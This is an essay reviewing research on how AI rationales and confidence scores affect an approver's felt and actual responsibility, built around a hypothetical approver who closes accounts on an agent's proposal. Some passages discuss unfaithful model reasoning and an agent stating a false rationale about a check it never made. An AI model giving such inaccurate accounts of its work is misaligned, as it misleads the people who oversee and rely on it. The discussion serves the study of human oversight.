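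The effect of a confidence score on felt responsibility is hard to predict from the findings on control. A high score gives Dana an excuse, because she can say that anyone would have trusted 96%. But if the prompt had shown 60% and she had approved anyway, she would have ignored a warning and could hardly tell herself that the agent had misled her. Compared with no score, a high score might therefore lower felt responsibility and a low one might raise it. An experiment that compared only "score" with "no score" could average the two effects and find no difference.

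The stakes in the dot task were also low, since a mistake led only to a red cross on the screen. A confidence score that makes someone feel more in control there may not do the same for a person who has to decide whether to cut off 412 customers.

### Feeling in control without having control

*Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they aren't, or not feel in control when their actions are decisive. Pagliari and colleagues describe a dot-moving game in which a computer ignored the player's wrong commands. When delays made the game hard, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer obeyed every command. They had less control over the dot but got the result they wanted more often. In a similar experiment, participants still felt more agency even when the researchers had told them that the computer was responsible for the improvement.

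An explanation can have the same effect. When a system has already fixed the direction, displaying its confidence or purpose may make a person feel more in control, but it gives them no power over the direction. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that illusions of control are common when people work with machines, and say that the ethical questions these raise have to be weighed against benefits such as keeping an operator engaged. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that illusory agency may help in low-stakes settings such as training, but approval steps exist largely because the stakes are not low. An illusion of control might keep a pilot watching the instruments, but an approver whose refusals change nothing can't prevent a failure by staying alert, and she may later blame herself for something she could not have stopped.

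Explanations can also increase real control, if control means being able to get the result one wants. In the dot experiment, participants who could choose went the right way on 82% of trials with the score and 79% without it. The improvement was significant only with the most reliable system, where the sense of agency on the implicit measure was slightly weaker with the score than without it (121 ms against 134 ms). With the least reliable system, the score made the sense of agency on that measure much stronger but did not significantly improve people's choices. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures cover only free choices, while the timing figures include imposed ones. Still, it does not support the idea that an approver who feels more in control must have gained control.

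The rationale could give Dana real control if it reminds her of the telephone customers, but what she can do about them depends on the rest of the prompt. If she can remove those nine accounts and approve the other 403, the rationale has helped her make a better decision than the agent's. If she can only accept or refuse the whole batch, she can still protect the nine by refusing. If the agent would close the accounts whatever she answered, the rationale would only help her understand what was about to happen.

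## Do onlookers blame an approver less when an AI gave advice?

The patient's daughter, Dana's manager and perhaps a court will judge Dana's approval without knowing how much in control she felt. An approver who expects more blame for overruling the agent than for following it has a reason to click "yes". Legal scholars have a similar worry about judges. If a defendant reoffends, a judge who released them against an algorithm's advice has to explain that choice, while one who followed the advice can point to the score. In Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases, and suggested that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation.

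Approvers who expect AI advice to protect them from blame may be wrong. In experiments, AI advice reduced blame for the person who followed it in some situations but not in others, and usually protected them about as well as advice from a human would.

### Paying to punish someone

Onlookers lose no money by blaming someone in a questionnaire, so a high blame rating may not mean much. Some researchers therefore use costly punishment, in which an onlooker gives up their own money to take money from someone else. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* applied this method to a problem that already comes up in court, where lawyers have faced fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice.

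The researchers first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Each point was worth 4p. Some chose without advice, while others first read a recommendation written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative US sample of 633 evaluators then judged ten combinations of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. The researchers carried out the choices of one evaluator in ten. The money column below is calculated from the published averages.

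| Advice before a selfish choice | Points evaluators spent | Money the decision-maker lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 65p |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | 52p |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 | 52p |
| Unselfish, from a person | 6.21 | 75p |
| Unselfish, from an AI | 6.03 | 72p |

Onlookers punished selfishness about a fifth less when the person had received selfish advice, and about an eighth more when the person had ignored unselfish advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference. The experiment was large enough for this result to be informative, since the 95% intervals exclude differences of more than about half a point, or 6p.

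Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). They gave advisers about 37 when someone followed selfish advice and 16 when someone acted selfishly against unselfish advice. Human advisers got a slightly larger share than AI advisers, but punishment didn't show a matching difference. One possible reason is that evaluators paid less attention to the adviser because they could punish only the decision-maker.

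These evaluators knew which option the advice had recommended but not what reasons it gave. They were also punishing people who had deliberately kept money for themselves, whereas Dana made a mistake.

### Bad motives and bad judgement

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a study from MIT, found that AI advice also reduces blame for people whose decisions look racially biased. In scenarios covering courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, participants held the human less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. The reduction was about as large as with a human adviser.

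In two survey experiments, people did not blame a judge less when an algorithm had given advice. In the first, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Compared with a judge who decided alone, respondents placed slightly more blame on a judge who had agreed with an algorithm's recommendation of probation (by 9% of the scale) or overruled its recommendation of prison (by 6%). Human advice had similar effects. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. The second experiment, with 1,423 people, found smaller differences in the same direction that were not statistically significant.

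The subject matter alone can't explain why the results conflict, because the MIT scenarios also included courts. The kind of wrongdoing may explain it better. A biased or selfish decision makes people wonder about the approver's motives, and AI advice suggests a less damning one, such as trust in a supposedly neutral system. Nobody suspects the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die, so there is no bad motive for the advice to excuse. In the path model of blame, the judge's blame depends instead on the obligation and capacity to prevent the harm, and relying on an algorithm can look like neglecting that obligation. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement assigned more blame, and this belief statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in blame when the judge agreed with the algorithm. But the increase was tiny in that sample, so this is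 only weak evidence. The studies also measured different things (money, responsibility and blame), which may account for some of the conflict.

Dana's case is more like the judge's, because she had no bad motive and approving closures is her job. Telling her manager or the daughter that "the agent recommended it" may therefore do little to reduce how much they blame her. The amount of blame could also depend on who is judging. Among respondents who read about a judge overruling the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least.

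### When the approver overrules the AI

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at refusals of AI advice. Its 2,808 participants were US adults, German adults and German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Sorting the US averages by the dose the patient received shows how much the AI's support changed the ratings.

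| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German adults gave a doctor similar credit for agreeing with the AI on the standard dose (0.30 points), but almost none for agreeing with it on the nonstandard one (0.07). How much the AI's support helps a doctor who departs from normal practice may therefore depend on who is judging.

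All the doctors in this experiment consulted an AI, so it can't show whether a doctor who hadn't consulted one would have been blamed more or less than they were. But the results do give approvers some reason to fear overruling an AI. If Dana refused the agent's proposal and leaving the accounts open led to a fraud, her refusal would be on record.

### Does explaining the decision move the blame?

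*Blaming Humans and Machines* tested whether an explanation changes how much onlookers blame the AI, its developer and its user. The "user" was the organisation that relied on the system, not an individual approver. In the first study, a company's AI rejected a job applicant named Taylor, giving no reason, citing her lack of experience, or citing the fact that she was a woman. In the other two studies, a hospital's AI gave Taylor low priority in the emergency room, with no reason, an ordinary medical reason or a discriminatory one. Taylor then either received medication or died. The percentages below show roughly how much of the variation in blame each difference accounted for.

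| What varied | Blame of the AI | Of the developer | Of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, hiring (209 people) | 1% (not significant) | 17% | 8% |
| Explanation, hospital (406 people) | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Explanation, hospital again (538 people) | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Outcome, hospital (406 people) | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Outcome, hospital again (538 people) | 4% | 3% | 8% |

The effects in the first three rows come from the discriminatory reasons. When the researchers combined the studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone. The results therefore don't support the idea that explanations help the public trace responsibility to humans, or the worry that they shift it to the machine. Blame changed when the explanation revealed something objectionable, and people then blamed the developer most. How much they blamed the user depended more on whether Taylor died.

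This is hard to apply to Dana's prompt because Taylor's AI made its own decisions, and no human in the story read its reason in time to act on it. The experiment shows how people react to an organisation whose system gives a bad reason, but not to a person who read the bad reason and approved anyway.

### Sharing credit and blame with a machine

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked how onlookers divide responsibility when the AI only assists. Their 746 participants read about a driver who either crashed or narrowly avoided a crash, in a car whose AI assistant was either active or inactive. They rated the driver and the assistant separately, from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was active, and the assistant's was 47 points higher but still 68 points below the driver's. When the driver avoided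 the crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points, and the two received about equal credit.

An approver could find this unfair, because people may give the agent much of the credit if it helps her prevent a disaster, but will mostly blame her if the disaster happens.

Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool, because 194 other participants who read about a warning system without AI showed no such pattern. The contrast is less clear for the driver. The ordinary system lowered the driver's rating by 17 points (interval 6 to 29), although this change was not significant in the researchers' main statistical model. Any warning device may slightly reduce the blame placed on the driver, and an AI may reduce it somewhat more.

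In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five experiments about an AI agent that hacks bank accounts. In the second, they varied how much the AI decided for itself, and participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame of the user | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal (money) and the means (hacking) | 87 | 47 |
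| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of who caused the losses followed the same pattern. Choosing the means made the largest difference, and an approval prompt shows the approver the means. If Dana tells an agent to "clean up the database" and it closes 412 accounts without asking, her case matches the second row. If it asks first and she agrees, onlookers may judge her more like the person in the first row, even though closing the accounts was the agent's idea. Carro and Lagnado did not test an approver, so this is a guess.

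Another of their experiments suggests that onlookers wouldn't excuse her much for only following a suggestion. When the AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, onlookers gave the human an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 57. They blamed the human as much as they blamed a user who had ordered an AI to do the hacking.

The evidence is less clear on whether blaming the machine reduces blame of the human. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Carro and Lagnado found something similar when they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI chose the means, blame of the user fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each party on a separate scale. But blame of the judge in the drunk-driving story did not fall.

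### The moral crumple zone

Onlookers can also blame a person who could hardly have changed the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on well-known accidents and their media coverage to develop the idea, mentioned earlier, of an operator who absorbs the blame for a failing system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes two cases. In 2018, an Uber car killed a cyclist whom its automated driving system had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. When Air France flight 447 crashed, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed.

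These cases show that such blame occurs, but not how common it is or whether people would blame the operator less if they knew how little control the operator had. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tests something close to the second question. In its first experiment, 260 participants read about an AI that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. They held a nurse who had to authorise each decision about as responsible as one who intervened only when necessary. They held the nurse far less responsible when the system ran without human control.

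The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the system was designed. Some participants read about a system that responded to the considerations that mattered to the people in charge and that at least one person properly understood. Others read about a system that met neither condition. Participants assigned more responsibility to the hospital's IT staff and its board when the system was poorly designed, but the design made no difference to how much they assigned to the nurse.

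This supports half of Elish's idea. Onlookers did not go easier on a nurse who had to oversee a badly designed system, but the nurse did not shield the people higher up, whom participants blamed more for the poor design. In real accidents, the public may never learn about design failures, and then the person who clicked is the easiest to identify.

### Could a rationale make the error look avoidable?

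Putting a reason on the prompt could increase the blame an approver receives, because it leaves a record that she had information. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* makes a related argument about people such as job applicants and patients. An explanation can suggest that they had control over the algorithm when they had none, and designers could then use them as scapegoats. An approver is easier to scapegoat than an applicant, because she reads the reason before the decision takes effect and really can refuse.

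Mock jurors provide the closest evidence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. According to AZmed, which makes AI software for radiology, the 1,334 participants considered either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. The AI's warning made the mistake look avoidable, with some justification, since the radiologist could have acted on it.

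Information about the AI's accuracy also changed the verdicts. When jurors learned that half of the AI's warnings about bleeds were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for ignoring a warning fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often it wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share from half to a third, as Brown University reports. A confidence score might therefore affect how onlookers judge Dana, as well as how she judges herself. But the jurors learned the system's general error rates, not a score the radiologist had seen for that scan.

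Jurors also cared about how the radiologist had worked. In a follow-up by the same team, reported by Penn State, the AI again caught a bleed that the radiologist missed. Mock jurors judged one of two versions of the case, with the same mistake and the same brain damage in each. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's alert already showing. Only 53% did when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the alert.

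None of this evidence directly tests whether an AI's rationale changes how much onlookers blame the approver. The radiologist overruled an AI that was right, while Dana followed one that was wrong, and a flag on a scan is a recommendation rather than a reason. *Blaming Humans and Machines* cites an early experiment in which people blamed users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake, the opposite of the effect we would expect from hindsight. The machine seems to have given that explanation after the mistake, so the explanation could make the machine look at fault without suggesting that the user had missed a warning.

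Dana read her rationale before the harm happened, but anyone who investigates will read it afterwards. When her manager opens the approval log, he will already know about the man in hospital, and he will notice the flaw in the rationale first.

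## Does an explanation make the approver more responsible in fact?

Dana's manager may blame her when he reads the log, and she may blame herself, but both could be wrong. People can feel responsible for a crash nobody could have prevented, as in the drone experiment, or feel nothing about harm they should have stopped. Experiments on feelings and blame therefore can't settle whether a rationale makes her more responsible; that takes an argument about what responsibility requires.

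### The argument for giving reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person who decides with an AI's help often cannot be responsible without knowing the system's reasons. By "responsible" they mean that blame or praise would be fitting. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an AI-supported decision could do serious moral harm, someone should be responsible for it.
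2. Often the only suitable candidate is a person who sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know its morally relevant features.
4. Without the system's reasons, the person is often not in that position.
5. So that person often needs the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues defend the first premise with the example of April, a Black woman whom a hiring system rejects because of her race and gender. If nobody is responsible, April is morally in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though many people built, bought and used the system. They think she should be able to blame someone and demand an apology. They also expect people who can be blamed to decide more carefully.

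The second premise rules out relying on the developers. Developers can be responsible for careless design, but they may not have been careless. Even the least biased system possible may treat a few unusual applicants unfairly in ways nobody could foresee. Baum and colleagues make exceptions where the stakes are very low or there is no time to hand over the decision. This part of the argument comes close to recommending a liability sponge, since it puts a person in place partly so that there is someone to blame. The argument avoids this by requiring the person to have the relevant knowledge.

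The knowledge premise depends on how we describe an action. Herbert, a human resources manager, follows the system's recommendation and rejects April. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, so he has good grounds to believe it is unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. According to Baum and colleagues, he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. Similarly, "closing inactive accounts" and "stopping a patient's medicine" describe the same click by Dana. The rationale about sign-ins gave her a way to infer the second description from the first.

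### When the person and the system disagree

In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out of its top three. Her relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and knowledge of a foreign language give him good but not conclusive reasons to pick her. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her.

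If Herbert could see the system's reasons, he could look for the source of the disagreement. He and the system may have different facts, for example about how much experience April has, or they may weigh the same facts differently. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system counts this against April, while Herbert, an unscrupulous man in this version, counts it in her favour because her family must be rich and well connected. Once he knows how the system treated the bribe, he can reconsider his own view or overrule the system. Either way, the explanation makes him responsible for his decision, though it doesn't guarantee that he makes a good one.

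A confidence score would not have the same effect as an explanation, because a score of 96% would not help Herbert discover that he was discriminating. Baum and colleagues concede that a system's track record can sometimes give a person a non-arbitrary way to choose whom to believe, and a well-calibrated score might too.

They conclude that recommendations without reasons are pointless when the person already agrees, and damage responsibility when the person disagrees and can't tell who is right. The first claim is too strong, because two judges who independently reach the same answer each have more reason to be confident. The second claim doesn't fit Dana well, because she had no list of her own before the prompt arrived. A simpler and better argument for giving her reasons is that they may show her what she is really about to do.

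*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, includes a rebuttal from some writers on medical AI that accuracy is enough for responsible use, even without reasons. If Dana's agent were almost never wrong, she could reasonably approve its proposals without knowing the reasons. But having acted reasonably would be closer to an excuse for the rare disaster than a ground for holding her responsible for it. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) goes further and argues that people who approve an opaque system's decisions without knowing the reasons act as its instruments, since the only reason they could give is that "the AI said so".

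Reasons are not enough either. A later paper that Baum co-wrote, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), adds self-control to the causal and epistemic conditions. The person must be able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Explanations, training, expertise and enough time all help with knowledge. But explanations can't make up for a stop button that doesn't work, or for a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Adding a rationale to Dana's prompt therefore makes her more responsible only if she can also refuse effectively and is in a fit state to read it.

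### The objection that explanations mislead

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, is the main challenge to this optimism. It concerns explanations that a system produces after reaching its decision. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to a person's reasons for acting. People are therefore more likely to blame software that appears to give its reasons, and its designers can encourage this by emphasising the algorithm's role and playing down their own.

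They also argue that such explanations can create a false sense of understanding and control. A heat map shows which part of an image mattered but not how the system used it. A loan applicant who learns that she had too little collateral may be unable to do anything about it. The paper is mostly about people like her and has only a paragraph on users such as Dana. Such users have power over the people affected but are subject to the designers' power, and they can end up in a moral crumple zone.

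The best reply starts by separating the worry about blame, which concerns whom people *hold* responsible, from Baum and colleagues' concern with who *is* responsible. If the public wrongly blames an agent because it explains itself well, Dana and the developers are as responsible as before. The prediction about blame also did poorly when three of the same four researchers tested it in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. Explanations can expose developers as well as hide them, since a person who sees the reasons for many recommendations is well placed to notice that a system is faulty. A few philosophers would also question whether blaming the system is always a mistake, and *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that it need not be.

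The complaint about false understanding is more serious, because Baum and colleagues' own argument depends on knowledge. They reply that the explanation must give information that actually contributed to the output, not a confabulation. But where nobody can read a complex model's reasons directly, they would accept an approximation, explaining the output with a simpler model that behaves in much the same way for similar cases. That simpler model can be close enough for most purposes and still be wrong about the nine customers who matter here.

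AI agents built on language models can easily write a reason that fails the condition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how it reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained to reason step by step mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. An approver can't tell from the wording of a prompt whether the reason it gives is the real one. The reply to Lima and colleagues therefore works only if someone else, usually the developer, has checked that the agent's stated reasons match what it relied on.

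This is compatible with what Lima and colleagues propose. They prefer systems that people can understand directly to systems that generate explanations afterwards, and they want the law to set the duties of designers and users in advance.

### Whose judgement was it?

Even if the reasons are accurate and Dana reads them, something can still be missing, according to Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* (2024). He separates three questions about a decision: whether blame or praise is fitting (what Baum and colleagues mean by responsibility), whether the person can explain and justify the decision (answerability), and whether it expresses the person's own values (attributability).

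Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who values diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. When she reads every application herself, those values shape her choice and make it hers. If she instead follows a system's ranking without understanding how it weighs experience against education or diversity, somebody else's values have shaped the result. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a tool's built-in values strongly influence a decision and the person has not endorsed them. If the system's built-in values happen to match Susan's but she doesn't know that, the gap remains because the choice still doesn't express her judgement.

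A person can therefore be the right one to answer for a decision without fully owning it. Susan signed the offer and can repeat the system's reasons to a rejected candidate, but unless she accepts how it weighed them, she is passing on its judgement. Zeiser thinks that being able to justify a decision properly, which takes more than repeating reasons, is good evidence of owning it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) discusses the related problem of AI-shaped judgements that no accountable person or institution will stand behind. Susan, by contrast, might willingly stand behind her hiring decision even though she contributed little of the judgement in it.

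This is why it matters whether an AI gives a recommendation or only information. A recommendation about what to do depends on a goal and a way of weighing downsides. If a system only classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Dana gets a recommendation if the AI tells her "Close these 412 accounts", but if it tells her "These 412 customers have not signed in for 24 months", she still has to decide whether that is a good reason to close an account.

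Zeiser acknowledges that the difference is one of degree, because information also depends on value judgements. Someone chose to count sign-ins but not telephone orders, and chose 24 months over 36. Dana would be more fully responsible for the decision if she could see and change those choices, for example by exempting anyone who has ordered in the past year.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) adds that reasons often don't settle what to do. Suppose an AI recommends giving an organ to one patient, but there are also good reasons to give it to another. If the system cites only the first patient's age, the doctor can confirm that the choice was acceptable but can't explain why it was preferable. She would need to know how the system resolved the trade-off, and there may be no correct set of weights to report. Kozlovski concludes that access to a system's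 reasons is far from sufficient, though it may be enough to catch plainly bad ones such as racial bias. Dana's case is mostly of that simpler kind. A patient's medicine clearly matters more than a tidy database, so she needed to know about the telephone orders more than she needed guidance on how to weigh them.

### A plausible but false rationale

Suppose Dana's prompt had given another reason: "None of these customers has ordered or signed in for 24 months." She reads it, finds it sensible and approves. But the agent had checked only sign-ins, and the nine telephone customers had been ordering every month. None of these writers discusses this case, but their arguments imply different answers.

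For Baum and colleagues, Dana is responsible for closing the accounts. Whether she is also responsible for cutting off active customers depends on whether she was in a position to know she was doing so. If the prompt was her only source, she was not in that position. The false reason may have left her worse off than no reason, because she might have looked further without it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) notes that ignorance excuses someone only if it is not negligent. If the order dates were one click away, not clicking might be negligent for an irreversible batch of 412 closures but reasonable for a routine batch. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the pharmacy could share the responsibility if it had the power and knowledge to prevent the harm.

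It also matters how the rationale came to be false. Suppose the agent had relied on an order file that left out telephone orders. The stated reason would still be false, but it would be the agent's real reason. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since people also act on mistaken beliefs, such as eating spinach because they think it is a good source of iron. If the prompt named the file, Dana could recognise the error from what she knows about telephone orders. When the agent claims a check it never made, there is no such error for her to find.

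Lima and colleagues would probably look first to the designers, who decided what the prompt would display and whether anyone would check it. They argue that a false sense of understanding can't make the people subject to a decision responsible for it. This applies only partly to Dana, who, unlike the patient, could have refused. Their warning about scapegoats fits her better. The log would show that she received a clear reason and approved, so the vendor could present her as fully informed when she was misinformed.

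In Zeiser's sense, the decision to cut off the nine was not Dana's, because the agent applied a standard she had never endorsed. She accepted a rule for closing the accounts of customers who neither order nor sign in, but the agent applied a rule for customers who don't sign in. The decision would not have been hers even if none of the nine had come to harm. She could still deserve blame, because Zeiser allows that someone who can't properly justify a decision may have been negligent in relying on an opaque system.

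These answers are compatible because they concern different kinds of responsibility. Baum and colleagues' test is the most useful for deciding whether Dana deserves blame for the missed tablets. A false rationale counts against her only if she could reasonably have been expected to recognize that it was false.

The patient's daughter is also owed an explanation. Coeckelbergh argues that explanations are owed to the people a decision affects, not only to the person who makes it. If Dana repeats the rationale, she will tell the daughter in good faith that her father had stopped ordering his tablets. Dana can't give a true account until someone finds out what the agent actually checked.

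## Do people who feel more responsible check more carefully?

Dana could have caught the false rationale by looking up the order dates. Designers often hope that an explanation will help an approver feel responsible, and that feeling responsible will lead her to do this kind of checking. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people think harder when they expect to have to justify a decision. Sometimes they do, but experiments with automated advice have had mixed results, and explanations can lead people to follow bad advice more closely.

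### When accountability makes people think harder

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory of accountability assumes that people save mental effort where they can. When they have to justify a decision to someone whose opinion they know, they can save effort by adopting that opinion. Dana can approve the closures and expect no objection if she knows that her manager wants a smaller database. But if she doesn't know what an auditor will think, she has to look for the weak points herself.

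In the late 1990s, Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner set out conditions under which accountability improves thinking. Three of them matter most here:

- The person does not know the audience's views.
- The person learns that they will have to justify the decision before they make it. People who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already done.
- The audience cares more about how the person decided than about how things turned out.

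Tetlock called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He added that people must respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the many forms an employer could choose from, even for a single intelligence analyst. For example, the reviewers could be collaborative or adversarial, and the analyst might or might not know their views.

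An ordinary approval log meets only one of the three conditions. Dana knows about the log in advance, but she knows what her manager wants, and he opens it only after something goes wrong.

### Early experiments with automated aids

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows why researchers wanted to reduce the errors people make when they rely on automated aids. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and students who had it overlooked 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate. They underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it detected about 81% of events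 when it detected 94%. Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 against 83.7).

Holding people accountable seemed promising. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier flight simulation in which people checked the automation more and made better decisions when the researchers had made them responsible for their overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less accurate aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable.

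In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to double-check, without one causing the other.

### Telling people that they are responsible

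Kupfer and colleagues ran a more recent test in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

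All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors, so checking was essential. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average | Description only | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
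|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The researchers had predicted that each notice would increase checking and improve choices. Both predictions failed for the responsibility notice. The error warning increased some kinds of checking, and people who read it thought they had chosen better, but they hadn't. In the second job, the only check these people did significantly more than the control group was reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which didn't reveal the planted errors.

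It is less certain that the notice made people feel more responsible. People rated their agreement with the statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision "due to the GDPR", the data protection law. Only one group had read about that law, so someone in another group could have felt entirely responsible and still disagreed. The statement also combined a feeling with a claim about behaviour, and the people who agreed with it most had not opened significantly more pages than the control group.

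The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the first job, the responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the control group, with a 95% interval from four fewer to eight more. Eight more would have nearly doubled the amount of checking. Choices had little room to improve, because all the groups already picked more than four suitable applicants out of five.

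Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice may have failed because it made people responsible for the outcome, not for how they decided. This doesn't fit the wording well, since participants knew beforehand that they would have to explain their reasoning. They also had no obvious way of knowing what the researchers wanted to hear, so the notice came close to meeting Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The researchers also suggest, more convincingly, that the control group may have felt accountable too, because people in a laboratory expect somebody to evaluate them whatever their instructions say. Dana's twentieth prompt of the morning is unlikely to make her expect that, so a notice could have more effect at work than in the laboratory, at least until she stopped noticing it.

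### Giving people something to lose

Responsibility at work usually comes with consequences. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, simulated these with financial penalties. They analysed data from 85 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong about half the time. Some workers expected fixed pay, while others expected to lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on low-stakes ones.

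In Haduong and Smith's study, people with more to lose were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. They were no better at resisting it when it was wrong, and on low-stakes reviews they were worse. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that high stakes led people to use advice more appropriately. The effects were also tiny, with accuracy at 48% on fixed pay and 49% with money at risk.

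A larger change occurred in an experiment with 450 people, reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those who could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, either could have caused the change. Feedback shows people that the AI makes mistakes, as the warning in the dashboard experiment did. It may be easier to get people to check by giving them a reason to doubt the AI than by reminding them whose decision it is. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because the usual design of AI-assisted decisions gives them the wrong incentives.

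### What explanations do to checking

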